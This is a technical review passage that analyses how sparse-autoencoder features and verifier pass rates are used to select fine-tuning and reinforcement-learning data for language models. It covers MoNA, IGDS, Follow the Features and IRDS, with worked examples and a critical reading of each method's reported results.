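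### Transfer between models

Unlike the three selectors, FAC Synthesis takes its features from the same model that the examples are meant for, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in toxicity detection, reward modelling and steering. For instruction following, the trained model is the older Llama-3-8B. To test whether the data suits the model it came from best, Li and colleagues trained three models on one toxicity dataset, built from Llama's features and generated with Llama. They updated only a final classification layer.

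| Trained model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.97 | 49.12 | 10.15 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 27.66 | 47.23 | 19.57 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.44 | 68.20 | 16.76 |

The model that supplied the features improved the least. The examples are ordinary text about topics such as robbery and cheating, and a varied set of toxic queries would probably help any classifier, wherever the list of topics came from. Li and colleagues take the results as a sign that different model families share a feature space, which may be true, but the table doesn't establish it.

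In a second, more direct test, Li and colleagues tried every combination of three feature sources, three generators and three trained models. When Qwen2 was the trained model, Llama's features produced better data than Qwen2's own features, by 1.60 to 5.13 points depending on the generator, even though Qwen2 was the much better toxicity classifier before training. The Llama SAE may have cleaner features. Whatever the reason, Qwen2's own activations were not the best guide to which data would help it. This fits how FAC defines a gap, by comparing one dataset with another. A feature can be missing from the data even though the model already handles the concept well, and FAC doesn't check for that.

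## Choosing examples that activate task-related features

A coverage rule gives a new feature about cooking the same weight as a new feature about geometry. That suits a general assistant, but a developer who wants a model to do well at school mathematics would prefer mathematical examples. The developer can select examples whose overall pattern of features resembles that of a few known task examples, or identify individual features that matter for the task and select examples that activate them strongly.

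### Matching the feature pattern of a few target examples

Ma, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations*, compare whole patterns. Their method, MoNA, needs only a handful of target examples, from 9 for TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, to 285 for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It runs the target examples and every candidate through Llama-3-8B, applies a public TopK SAE to the second-to-last layer, and keeps 192 features per token. Averaging over the tokens gives one vector $z$ per example, and averaging the target vectors gives a prototype $z^{\text{tgt}}$ of the task. The score of a candidate is its generalised Jaccard similarity to the prototype:

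$$\delta = \frac{\sum_k \min\left(z_k,\ z^{\text{tgt}}_k\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(z_k,\ z^{\text{tgt}}_k\right)}$$

where $k$ runs over the features. The score is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for vectors with no active feature in common.

Suppose the prototype has strength 2 for "geometry", 1 for "digits" and 1 for "question". A candidate with strengths 1.5, 1 and 0.5 scores $3/4 = 0.75$. A candidate with twice the prototype's strength on all three features scores $4/8 = 0.5$, although its cosine similarity would be 1, because cosine similarity compares only directions. MoNA therefore lowers the score when a feature is either more or less active than in the target examples.

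Averaging feature activations over tokens matters because summing them gives long examples large vectors, and the highest scores then go to candidates about as long as the targets. For GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, the target examples had a mean length of 190 tokens. Summing selected examples with a mean length of 213 tokens and led to a score of 64.06 per cent, while averaging selected examples with a mean length of 323 tokens and led to 67.93 per cent. Averaging doesn't completely remove the link with length. On four of the five tasks that Ma and colleagues checked, the examples MoNA selected were longer than random ones, and no experiment held length fixed.

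In the main experiments, each method selected 5 per cent of a pool for each target task. One pool was OpenHermes-2.5, which has a million examples. The other was a mixture of 270,000 examples from an earlier selection method called LESS. The table gives averages over five tasks for OpenHermes and three for the LESS pool.

| Model and pool | Before training | All data | Random 5% | Best other method | MoNA |
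|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHermes | 51.68 | 54.23 | 52.69 | 54.74 | 55.75 |
| Llama-2-13B, OpenHermes | 36.69 | 45.64 | 41.72 | 46.18 | 46.65 |
| OLMo-7B, OpenHermes | 22.74 | 32.62 | 26.26 | 31.99 | 32.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LESS pool | 66.55 | 67.19 | 66.08 | 65.41 | 67.20 |
| OLMo-7B, LESS pool | 30.02 | 33.87 | 30.45 | 33.52 | 34.71 |

MoNA beat random selection by 1.1 to 6.2 points. Its lead over the best competing method was smaller, and in three of the five rows that method was BM25, a keyword-matching formula from search engines. A good part of the benefit therefore comes from selecting relevant text by any reasonable method. With Llama-3.1-8B and the LESS pool, all seven competing methods did worse than random selection, and with 10 per cent of that pool MoNA's lead over it shrank to 0.3 points. The comparison with training on all the data also slightly favours MoNA,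 because MoNA selects a different subset for each task, while training on everything produces one model for all of them.

Ma and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the OpenHermes examples least similar to the task. Its GSM8K score fell from 55.50 before fine-tuning to 33.06. Similarity to the task clearly matters at the extremes, but the lowest-ranked examples may differ from the target in format as much as in subject.

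The evidence that the SAE itself helps is less clear. On the LESS pool, SAE features averaged 67.20, ordinary neurons 65.95 and dense activations 65.19. But the dense score is the same as that of a baseline for which Ma and colleagues used cosine similarity, and in a separate test on OpenHermes, switching from Jaccard to cosine similarity lowered the SAE version's score by 2.5 points. Some of the SAE's advantage may therefore come from the similarity measure. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) does not use an SAE. It builds a task profile from the change in each ordinary neuron's activation between the first and last tokens of in-domain examples, and uses that profile to guide selection.

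Ma and colleagues call their approach model-centric, but they take the features from Llama-3-8B even when they train OLMo or Llama-2. Their results provide previously missing evidence on the choice of layer. Features from layer 16, halfway through the network, gave a five-task average of 55.64, almost the same as features from the second-to-last layer.

### Testing features by amplifying them

A task prototype includes every feature that is active on the target examples, even those for punctuation and layout. *From Insight to Action* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, ACL 2026) presents Interpretability-Guided Data Selection (IGDS), a method meant to isolate the few features that affect how well a model does the task.

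IGDS starts by running an instruction-tuned model on $N$ examples of the task and reading the SAE at a single token position $t^*$. This is the colon just before the answer begins, as in "Solution:" or "Translation:". A feature $f$ with strength $a_f$ becomes a candidate if it is active on at least 80 per cent of the examples:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[a_f(x_i, t^*) > 0\right] \geq 0.8$$

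This removes nearly everything. For mathematics on Gemma-2-2B, about nine features in every 10,000 remained. But a feature can be active on every mathematics problem and have nothing to do with solving it, so IGDS next tests the candidates by intervention. For each one, it adds the feature's decoder direction $w_f$, multiplied by the feature's current strength, to the model's activation $h$:

$$h_{\text{ampl}} = h + a_f(h)\, w_f$$

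The activation already contains roughly this amount of the feature, so the addition doubles it. The model then answers $M$ validation examples with and without the change, and the feature's score is the average difference in task performance $P$:

$$\Delta(f) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[P_{\text{ampl}}(x_i) - P_{\text{ori}}(x_i)\right]$$

IGDS keeps the $K$ features with the largest $\Delta$ and ranks each example in the pool by their summed strength at the same position:

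$$S(x) = \sum_{f \in \text{top } K} a_f(x, t^*)$$

Here is a small case with invented features and ten task examples.

| Feature | Active on | Change in task score when amplified | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | 9 of 10 | +6 | keep |
| Final answer | 8 of 10 | +2 | keep if K = 2 |
| Line break | 10 of 10 | −1 | discard |
| Geometry | 4 of 10 | not tested | discard |

The pool contains four examples, and the budget is half of them.

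| Example | Worked solution | Final answer | Score, K = 1 | Score, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| D | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

With one feature, IGDS selects A and C, and with two it selects B and A. The sum ignores the size of each feature's effect, so a unit of "final answer" counts as much as a unit of "worked solution", even though amplifying "worked solution" helped three times as much. Shi and colleagues set $K$ to 1 in their main experiments, so the sum has only one term, the strength of one feature on one token.

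Because these models process text from left to right, the activation at the colon depends only on the prompt. Two examples with the same problem therefore get identical scores even if one solution is correct and the other is wrong, which Shi and colleagues don't discuss. IGDS ranks questions, although SFT trains the model to reproduce the answers.

For mathematics, the best feature in Gemma-2-2B was number 11575 in layer 14, and amplifying it raised accuracy by 12 points. The best features in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B raised it by only 1.5 and 1.8 points. Gemma's feature ranked first whether Shi and colleagues searched with GSM8K, MATH-500 or OpenR1 problems, which is good evidence that its ranking doesn't depend on one dataset. It is less clear what the feature represents. Amplifying it makes words like "answer" and "final" more frequent. Feature 892 in layer 11, the best one for English-to-Chinese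 translation, also ranked fifth for mathematics in the search with MATH-500. A feature that helps with both tasks probably has more to do with starting an answer than with either skill.

### IGDS results with half the data

Shi and colleagues selected half of each pool and trained for one epoch. The mathematics pool had 93,700 problems from OpenR1-Math. They tested mathematics on MATH-500, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was correct. They scored summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, and translations with COMET, a learned measure of quality. They compared their method with a filter that keeps the examples with the lowest loss, a difficulty score called IFD and a diversity method called ZIP.

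| Task | Model | Before training | All data | Random half | Best other method | IGDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemma-2-2B | 11.2 | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 37.8 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 45.0 | 40.8 | 37.2 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 55.7 | 60.8 | 58.7 | 60.5 | 61.1 |
| Summarisation | Gemma-2-2B | 0.220 | 0.450 | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.452 |
| Summarisation | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.011 | 0.260 | 0.254 | 0.258 | 0.261 |
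| Summarisation | Qwen3-8B | 0.312 | 0.489 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.490 |
| Translation | Gemma-2-2B | 26.92 | 65.93 | 62.92 | 64.19 | 68.14 |
| Translation | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.11 | 77.68 | 70.78 | 76.82 | 78.45 |
| Translation | Qwen3-8B | 81.30 | 82.71 | 82.61 | 82.69 | 83.07 |

The 17.4 per cent improvement over training on all the data, reported in the abstract, is a relative figure for the first row, where the score rises from 32.2 to 37.8. That is 5.6 points, or 28 more problems solved on a test of 500. The corresponding lead is four problems for Llama and one or two for Qwen, and the summarisation leads over the full dataset are only 0.001 or 0.002. Shi and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so most of these leads could be noise. The more persuasive evidence for IGDS is that it came first in all nine rows and beat training on a random half of the data by 8.6, 5.0 and 2.4 points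 in mathematics.

They suggest that Qwen gained least because their SAEs covered only seven of its 36 layers. Qwen also had less to gain, since training on all the data improved its mathematics score by 5 points, compared with 21 for Gemma.

Shi and colleagues took the features from the instruction-tuned versions of the three models because they wanted models that already recognise the tasks. They then started training from the base versions. An example's score therefore reflects how the instruction-tuned version responds to the question, and is little guide to what the base model still has to learn.

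Ablations on Gemma-2-2B indicate that the choice of feature matters. When Shi and colleagues drew the candidate features at random instead of by frequency, the mathematics score dropped to 29.2, the same as training on a random half of the data. When they skipped the intervention test and scored examples with all the frequent features, the score was 33.0. More surprisingly, using the three best features gave 37.2, but using the five best gave 31.8, which is lower than training on the full dataset. They attribute this to noise from less useful features. Scale may also contribute, because the five features are in different layers and their activations are simply summed, so the larger activations that tend to occur in later layers dominate the score.

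On Llama-3.1-8B, scoring the mathematics pool took 2.5 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the low-loss filter. The explanation for this speed mentions only a forward pass over the pool, so the 2.5 hours seems to exclude the intervention tests, in which the model answers the validation examples again for every candidate feature.

### Ranking features by their prominence in the dataset

IGDS needs a task with a score. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, do without one and assume that the most prominent features of a good instruction dataset are the ones worth preserving in a small subset. They rate the importance of feature $j$ as

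$$I_j = \frac{\mu_j\,\|w_j\|}{H(F_j \mid F_j > 0)}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the feature's mean activation over the dataset, $\|w_j\|$ is the length of its decoder vector, and $H$ is the entropy of its strengths when it is active, a measure of how widely they vary. For a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation 1, the entropy is 1.42, and with standard deviation 10 it is 3.72. If both decoder vectors have length one, a steady feature with a mean of 2 and the smaller spread gets $2/1.42 = 1.41$, while an erratic one with a mean of 4 and the larger spread gets $4/3.72 = 1.08$. The reason for preferring steady features is that they should be easier to learn.

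The method (FtF) takes the $k$ most important features and, to add diversity, replaces the least important fifth with features drawn at random from the rest of the dictionary. It scores each example by the mean strength of the resulting features on the last token, selects the top $N$ examples, and trains on them in descending order of score. Swift and Psounis used $k = 5$, so one of the five features was random. They set $N = 100$ and limited each example to 256 tokens. They took the features from Gemma 3 12B regardless of which model they trained.

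The experiments compared FtF with random selection, the full dataset and two established methods, GRAPE and S2L. GRAPE favors examples to which the model to be trained already assigns high probability, and S2L tracks how the loss on each example changes as a small model trains. The evaluation combined the win rate on 300 AlpacaEval prompts and the average score on six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks using a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. The results are averages over three runs.

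| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B: win rate | Benchmarks | Harmonic mean | Qwen 3 8B: win rate | Benchmarks | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 26.85 | 0.61 | 12.16 | 42.58 | 18.92 |
| Random 100 | 0.00 | 24.13 | 0.00 | 12.00 | 40.80 | 18.55 |
| GRAPE | 0.28 | 23.85 | 0.55 | 15.60 | 41.10 | 22.61 |
| S2L | 0.55 | 23.99 | 1.07 | 14.77 | 41.07 | 21.73 |
| FtF | 0.95 | 23.70 | 1.83 | 13.66 | 41.17 | 20.51 |

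Llama was trained on UltraChat, a dataset of 200,000 conversations, and Qwen on a cleaned version of Alpaca. For Llama, FtF has the best harmonic mean, but its win rate of 0.95 per cent is about three prompts out of 300, and its benchmark average is the lowest in the table, below random selection. For Qwen, FtF beats the full dataset by 1.59 points on the harmonic mean but scores below GRAPE and S2L. The full dataset gives the best benchmark average for both models. With a batch of 32 examples per GPU and a single pass through the data, 100 examples allow at most four updates to the model, so any of the methods is unlikely to have changed it much.

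The advantage also fades with larger subsets. In preliminary tests on SmolLM3 3B with Alpaca, FtF beat random selection on the harmonic mean by 4.18 to 2.77 with 100 examples and by 2.87 to 2.82 with 1,000. With 10,000 examples, random selection scored higher, 4.42 to 3.82, although FtF was slightly ahead on the benchmarks. Swift and Psounis suspect that random replacement hurts more when $k$ is large, since at $k = 200$ it replaces 40 important features. Their evidence on replacement is hard to interpret because, with five features, leaving out the random one lowered the score from 4.18 to 3.68, but a single feature with no diversity scored 4.17.

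The same four features ranked as most important for both UltraChat and Alpaca. Three of them have public descriptions: "possessive 's", "numbers after quotes" and "quotation marks followed by numbers". Swift and Psounis warn that these descriptions are mostly unverified, but if they are roughly right, FtF selects examples by punctuation near the end of the text. A feature can be strong, frequent and steady throughout a dataset because it is part of ordinary writing, which a pretrained model has already learned.

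### Does strong activation mean that there is more to learn?

IGDS and FtF both select the examples that activate certain features most strongly, on the theory that training on them reinforces something useful. But if a useful feature is already strongly active, the model may already handle the example well. In SFT, the push on the score of each correct token is proportional to $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the model's probability for that token. A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore gets a fiftieth of the push of a token with a probability of 0.5.

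Shi and colleagues provide partial evidence that strongly activating examples are not simply the ones the model already finds easy. Their low-loss baseline, which selects easy examples, scored 24.6 in mathematics on Gemma-2-2B, well below a random half of the data, while IGDS scored 37.8. They also report that models in which the feature was more active after training had better scores, but this correlation describes the models after training and doesn't show that weakly activating examples would have improved the models less.

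The best evidence for the objection comes from *Finding the Translation Switch*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), seven of whom also worked on IGDS. They select the examples that activate translation features the least. They looked for features that are active on most translation prompts and whose effects all point in nearly the same direction, and found 45 in Gemma-2-2B. Doubling the strength of one of them cut the share of unfaithful outputs, such as empty responses or text in the wrong language, from 19.15 to 10.42 per cent. This feature seems to start the task, since amplifying it makes the model write phrases like "Translation:" more often. Wu and colleagues reason that when an example fails to activate these features, the model hasn't recognised what to do, so training on that example should help.

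The training examples came from a pool of 100,000 English-to-Chinese sentence pairs. The low-activation rule applied only to pairs with high COMET scores, so poor translations were removed first. All the models were instruction-tuned. Each table cell gives the COMET score, followed by the percentage of unfaithful outputs.

| Model trained | Source of features | Random | Highest quality | High quality and high loss | High quality and low activation |
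|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | same model | 82.49 / 3.62 | 83.32 / 2.12 | 82.14 / 4.32 | 83.37 / 0.90 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | same model | 75.88 / 4.62 | 76.35 / 4.21 | 73.41 / 6.57 | 77.92 / 2.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 85.36 / 4.21 | 84.17 / 4.97 | 83.38 / 8.51 | 86.48 / 0.60 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Gemma-2-2B | 86.20 / 0.20 | 86.69 / 0.10 | 84.51 / 0.20 | 86.34 / 0.30 |

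Low activation gave the best result on both measures in the first three rows. On Gemma-2-2B, it barely improved COMET over selecting by quality alone, but it cut the share of unfaithful outputs by more than half. Selecting for high loss, the usual way to find hard examples, gave worse COMET scores than random selection for every model, so the benefit is specific to examples on which the model fails to recognise the task. Selecting for low activation had no advantage when Gemma's features were used with the larger Llama model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the features don't transfer between model families. However, only 0.2 per cent of that Llama model's outputs were unfaithful after training on random examples, so better selection could hardly reduce them further.

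Two papers with many of the same authors thus recommend opposite rules for English-to-Chinese translation, and each reports that its rule works. The starting models may explain part of this. Shi and colleagues trained base models, including a Gemma-2-2B that started with a COMET score of 26.92. A model that translates this poorly may benefit from clear, typical examples. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B started at 73.62 and could already translate most sentences, so the unusual prompts were the ones worth training on.

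The quality filter may also matter. Weak activation can mean that a prompt is sound but unfamiliar, or that it is garbled or off the task. IGDS has no filter to separate these cases, so discarding weakly activating examples removes both. This would fit its result on Gemma-2-2B mathematics, where dropping only the weakest 20 per cent of the pool was enough to beat the full dataset. Wu and colleagues remove poor translations before looking at activations, so more of the remaining weakly activating pairs should be sound.

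Neither team tested the opposite of its own selection rule. A fair test would use the same model, features and quality filter throughout, and train separately on the examples with the strongest, middling and weakest activation. Until someone does this, the IGDS results are much stronger evidence for choosing the right feature than for choosing the examples that activate it most.

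## Choosing reinforcement learning problems with features and verifier results

In reinforcement learning, the pass rate directly measures whether a model can already solve a problem, so a developer doesn't have to guess this from activations. But the pass rate doesn't indicate the problem's subject, so IRDS, which Li and colleagues (not the team behind FAC Synthesis) released in May 2026, combines pass rates with SAE features.

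### From features to groups

IRDS uses a separate final-layer SAE for each model. The SAE for Qwen3-4B has 81,920 features. Li and colleagues drop those that are active on fewer than 1 per cent or more than 80 per cent of the problems in the pool, then sort the remaining 42,473 into 256 groups, largely by which features tend to be active on the same problems. One group responds to questions about divisors, another to card probabilities and another to multiple-choice questions with five lettered options.

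Each problem then has 256 coordinates $\bar z_i$, one for the total activation of each group. Li and colleagues centre these coordinates, cap the most extreme problems and remove the direction that tracks the success rate. After this step, difficulty should affect the calculation mainly through the verifier's results.

### A difficulty weight and a trainability weight

The untrained model attempts every problem $G = 8$ times and succeeds $s_i$ times. If every true success rate $P_i$ is equally likely beforehand, the results turn this into a Beta distribution, which is narrower the more attempts there are. IRDS computes two averages over it:

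$$d_i = \mathbb{E}[-\log P_i] = \frac{1}{s_i+1} + \frac{1}{s_i+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{G+1}$$

$$r_i = \mathbb{E}[P_i(1-P_i)] = \frac{(f_i+1)(s_i+1)}{(G+2)(G+3)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difficulty weight, $r_i$ the trainability weight and $f_i = G - s_i$ the number of failures. With four successes, for example, $d_i = \frac15 + \frac16 + \frac17 + \frac18 + \frac19 \approx 0.75$ and $r_i = (5 \times 5)/(10 \times 11) \approx 0.23$.

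| Successes out of 8 | Difficulty | Trainability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Difficulty falls steadily as successes increase. Trainability is the expected variance of a right-or-wrong reward, so it peaks at four successes in eight attempts, where GRPO makes its largest updates. It stays above zero at zero and eight successes because a model that fails or succeeds on all eight attempts might not always do so.

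### Stretching the space towards failures

The weights describe single problems, and IRDS next uses them to find whole topics on which the model struggles. It computes two covariance matrices over the pool. These record how much each group of features varies and which groups vary together:

$$(\Sigma_d)_{ab} = \operatorname{mean}_i\big(\tilde d_i\, \bar z_{ia}\, \bar z_{ib}\big), \qquad (\Sigma_r)_{ab} = \operatorname{mean}_i\big(\tilde r_i\, \bar z_{ia}\, \bar z_{ib}\big)$$

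Here $\bar z_{ia}$ is the coordinate of problem $i$ for group $a$, and the mean runs over all problems. The tildes mean that Li and colleagues have rescaled each weight to average 1. Hard problems count for more in $\Sigma_d$ and trainable ones in $\Sigma_r$. The coverage metric compares the two:

$$M = R^{-1/2}\, D\, R^{-1/2}, \qquad D = \Sigma_d + \rho I, \quad R = \Sigma_r + \rho I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\rho = 0.1$ prevents division by very small numbers.

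Whitening usually means rescaling data so that it varies equally in every direction. IRDS whitens the trainable problems, then measures how much the hard problems vary in the rescaled space. A direction gets a value near 1 if it is equally prominent in both sets, however common it is, and a higher value if it is more prominent among the hard problems.

Suppose there are only two groups, geometry and divisors, which vary independently. Geometry has a variance of 4 among both the hard problems and the trainable ones, while divisors have variances of 2 and 0.5. Dividing the hard variance by the trainable variance gives 1 for geometry and 4 for divisors, so divisors get more weight even though geometry varies more among the hard problems. Ignoring $\rho$, $M$ has these ratios on its diagonal. IRDS multiplies each problem's coordinates by the square root of $M$, which leaves geometry unchanged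 and doubles divisors. The actual method stretches them less, because Li and colleagues first take the square root of each ratio and limit the result to between ½ and 2. No direction is then stretched more than twice as much as any other.

On its own, this would favour topics in which the model mostly fails, including problems it can't learn from yet. The final coordinates therefore also include the trainability of the individual problem:

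$$v_i = \sqrt{\tilde r_i}\; M^{1/2}\, \bar z_i$$

The selection rule depends on squared lengths, so a problem with no successes has 36 per cent of the weight of a problem with the same features and four successes.

The full method adds a second set of coordinates based on gradients. The model writes one answer to each problem, and Li and colleagues compute how training on that answer would change the weights. They compress this gradient and remove the part that the feature groups can predict. On Qwen3-1.7B, the groups explain only 2.4 per cent of the variation in the gradients.

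### How the log-determinant handles near-duplicates

If $\phi_i$ stands for a problem's complete coordinates, IRDS looks for the subset $S$ of a given size that maximises

$$\log\det\Big(I + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \phi_i^\top\Big)$$

*Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), which presents a competing method called DEPO, explains that a larger determinant means the selected examples span a larger volume in feature space. Two vectors that point the same way span almost no area, however long they are. *NADS* (2026), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, uses the same log-determinant term together with a separate utility score for each example.

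Checking every possible subset is out of the question, so IRDS adds one problem at a time. With $A_S$ for the matrix inside the determinant, the gain from adding problem $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \log\left(1 + \phi_i^\top A_S^{-1} \phi_i\right)$$

The example with geometry and divisors can continue with three problems of equal trainability, no gradient coordinates and a budget of two.

| Problem | Geometry, divisors | After stretching | Gain at the start | Gain after choosing A |
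|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1.5) | (0, 3) | 2.30 | – |
| B | (0, 1.4) | (0, 2.8) | 2.18 | 0.58 |
| C | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.61 | 1.61 |

IRDS selects A first. This makes the divisors entry of the matrix 10, so the gain from B drops to $\log(1 + 7.84/10) = 0.58$, while the gain from C stays the same. IRDS therefore selects C second, although B had a larger gain than C at the start. The determinant is 50 for A and C, compared with 17.84 for A and B. Without the stretching, C would have come first, because its original coordinate vector is the longest.

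"Counted once" is an approximation, because a near-duplicate still adds something, and a third copy would add even less. The greedy procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63 per cent of the best possible increase in the objective. This guarantee applies to volume in this space, not to the accuracy of the trained model.

In an example that Li and colleagues report from Qwen3-4B, IRDS selected a question about sums of digits and rejected one about the probability of drawing certain integers. Both were multiple-choice questions with five options, the model had failed each of them eight times, and they lay almost equally far along the leading direction of $M$ (0.919 and 0.907). Li and colleagues attribute the rejection partly to a trainability weight of zero, but their formula gives both questions the same weight of 0.08, so the rejection must be due to redundancy. The two questions mainly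 share a format, and a teacher wouldn't call them duplicates, although Li and colleagues report that surface features explain very little of the selection overall.

The subsets that IRDS selected were about as spread out as random ones. The effective number of groups covered, a standard measure of spread, was 128.7 for IRDS and 119.9 for a random subset on Qwen3-4B. On Qwen3-1.7B, the random subset was slightly more spread out. Between 22 and 24 per cent of the problems that IRDS chose for the Qwen models had identical results on all eight attempts. For Qwen3-4B, only 4 per cent of the chosen problems had eight successes, so the model had failed every attempt on nearly a fifth of the subset.

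One comparison raises doubts about whether the IRDS subset can be reproduced. Li and colleagues list a "rebuild" that applies the same kind of log-determinant selection to the same coordinates, but they don't explain how it differs from the original. On Qwen3-4B, the problems that appear in both subsets make up 26 per cent of the two combined. On Llama they make up 11 per cent, which is about what two random subsets of this size would share.

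### Results on mathematics problems

Each method selected 20 per cent (8,062) of the 40,309 mathematics problems in DeepScaleR. Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each subset using GRPO with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. To evaluate the models, they sampled 16 answers to each of 3,230 problems from six benchmarks and reported the average percentage correct.

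| Selection method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.2 | 46.5 | 22.1 |
| Token length | 53.9 | 43.1 | 21.7 |
| IFD | 60.4 | 44.9 | 21.2 |
| Highest perplexity | 60.4 | 45.1 | 20.8 |
| Middling perplexity | 62.9 | 46.7 | 21.4 |
| DEPO | 62.8 | 49.4 | 22.1 |
| LIMR | 63.1 | 50.2 | 21.5 |
| IRDS | 67.0 | 54.2 | 22.6 |

LIMR, the strongest competing method on the Qwen models, scores problems by how the model's rewards on them change during a preliminary training run. IRDS beat LIMR by about four points on both Qwen models. On Llama, IRDS beat random selection by only half a point, and no other method did better than random selection.

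The table has no results for the untrained models or for training on the whole pool, so readers cannot tell how much reinforcement learning improved the models or whether training on a fifth of the data worked as well as training on all of it.

The overall score weights each benchmark by its number of problems. OlympiadBench supplies 72 per cent of the problems, and its Chinese sections make up half of the evaluation. Most of IRDS's four-point lead over LIMR on Qwen3-4B comes from OlympiadBench, where IRDS scored 65.6 and LIMR 61.1. On MATH500, the lead was 2.2 points.

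The gains on competition problems look more impressive, with IRDS scoring 42.0 on AIME 2024 and LIMR 30.6. But the three competition sets are small, with 60, 46 and 30 problems, and together they contribute less than half a point to the overall lead. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that AIME 2024 scores can vary by up to 15 points between evaluation runs that use one answer per problem. Averaging 16 answers removes much of this variation. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) measured a standard deviation of 2.0 points on AIME 2024 with eight answers per problem, so sampling noise in the evaluation alone is unlikely to produce an 11-point gap.

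Li and colleagues trained each model only once per subset, so their results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. That variation depends on the setting. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a spread of 0.3 points over three runs of its method. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that training runs with different random seeds varied about twice as much as the sampling error of ±3.4 points on a test of 1,000 questions. Chance could easily produce a half-point lead on Llama. The four-point leads on Qwen are more credible because they appear on two models, but they need replication. When Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran IRDS on a different Qwen model in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, it gained only 0.6 points over training without selection.

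Li and colleagues also tried subsets of 10 and 30 per cent and report that IRDS came first every time. With 30 per cent, IRDS scored 68.8 on Qwen3-4B and LIMR scored 65.5. With 10 per cent, the reported score for IRDS is 63.8, but its scores on the individual benchmarks average about 61.1 when weighted in the same way, which is below LIMR's 62.3. One of the published numbers must be wrong, so this result shouldn't count as a win for IRDS.

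Training on mathematics did little harm to performance on other tasks. Li and colleagues tested the models on two programming benchmarks and ReClor, a test of logical reading comprehension. IRDS had the best average on Llama (48.2, against 45.5 for random selection) and on Qwen3-1.7B (49.9 against 48.3). On Qwen3-4B, random selection beat every other method, with 65.9 against 64.9 for IRDS. IRDS's whole deficit there comes from LiveCodeBench, a competition programming test, where it scored 32 and random selection scored 35.

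### Separating the verifier's contribution from the features'

To find out which parts of IRDS matter, Li and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time and trained the models again.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IRDS | 67.0 | 54.2 | 22.6 |
| No gradient coordinates | 64.2 | 53.0 | 21.9 |
| Trainability without difficulty | 63.8 | 52.9 | 21.9 |
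| Ranking by difficulty × trainability | 60.4 | 51.2 | 21.2 |
| No whitening ($M = I$) | 57.8 | 50.3 | 20.8 |
| Difficulty without trainability | 47.9 | 44.7 | 18.5 |
| Random selection | 56.2 | 46.5 | 22.1 |

Without the trainability weight, the score on Qwen3-4B drops by 19 points, to well below that of random selection. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the method selecting problems the model never solves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. It trained three models, each only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 35.45 after this training, compared with 46.68 after training on the full dataset and 36.13 with no training. The other two models also scored lower than with the full dataset, by 5.75 and 1.07 points.

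*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) seems to conflict with this finding, since it reports that problems with low pass rates are the most valuable for GRPO. But it counts a problem as one the model gets wrong if accuracy is below 25 per cent, which includes problems that the model occasionally solves and that can still produce a group with mixed results. The two findings are compatible if the most useful problems are hard ones that the model sometimes solves.

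A high trainability score doesn't guarantee a better model either. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes a filter that raised the share of groups with mixed results by 8 to 19 points in every setting but improved accuracy in only some of them. How much a model learns must therefore depend on something besides the number of usable groups, and the content of the problems is an obvious candidate.

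The ranking by difficulty times trainability ignores features, so it comes closest to testing verifier results alone. It beats random selection by 4.2 points on Qwen3-4B and falls 6.6 points short of full IRDS. Taken at face value, pass rates account for less than half of the total gain. However, the ranking uses pass rates poorly. It favors problems solved once, then twice, then never, which puts problems the model always fails ahead of those it solves three or four times. A better control would choose at random among problems with one to seven successes. Li and colleagues don't include one, so the contribution of the features remains uncertain.

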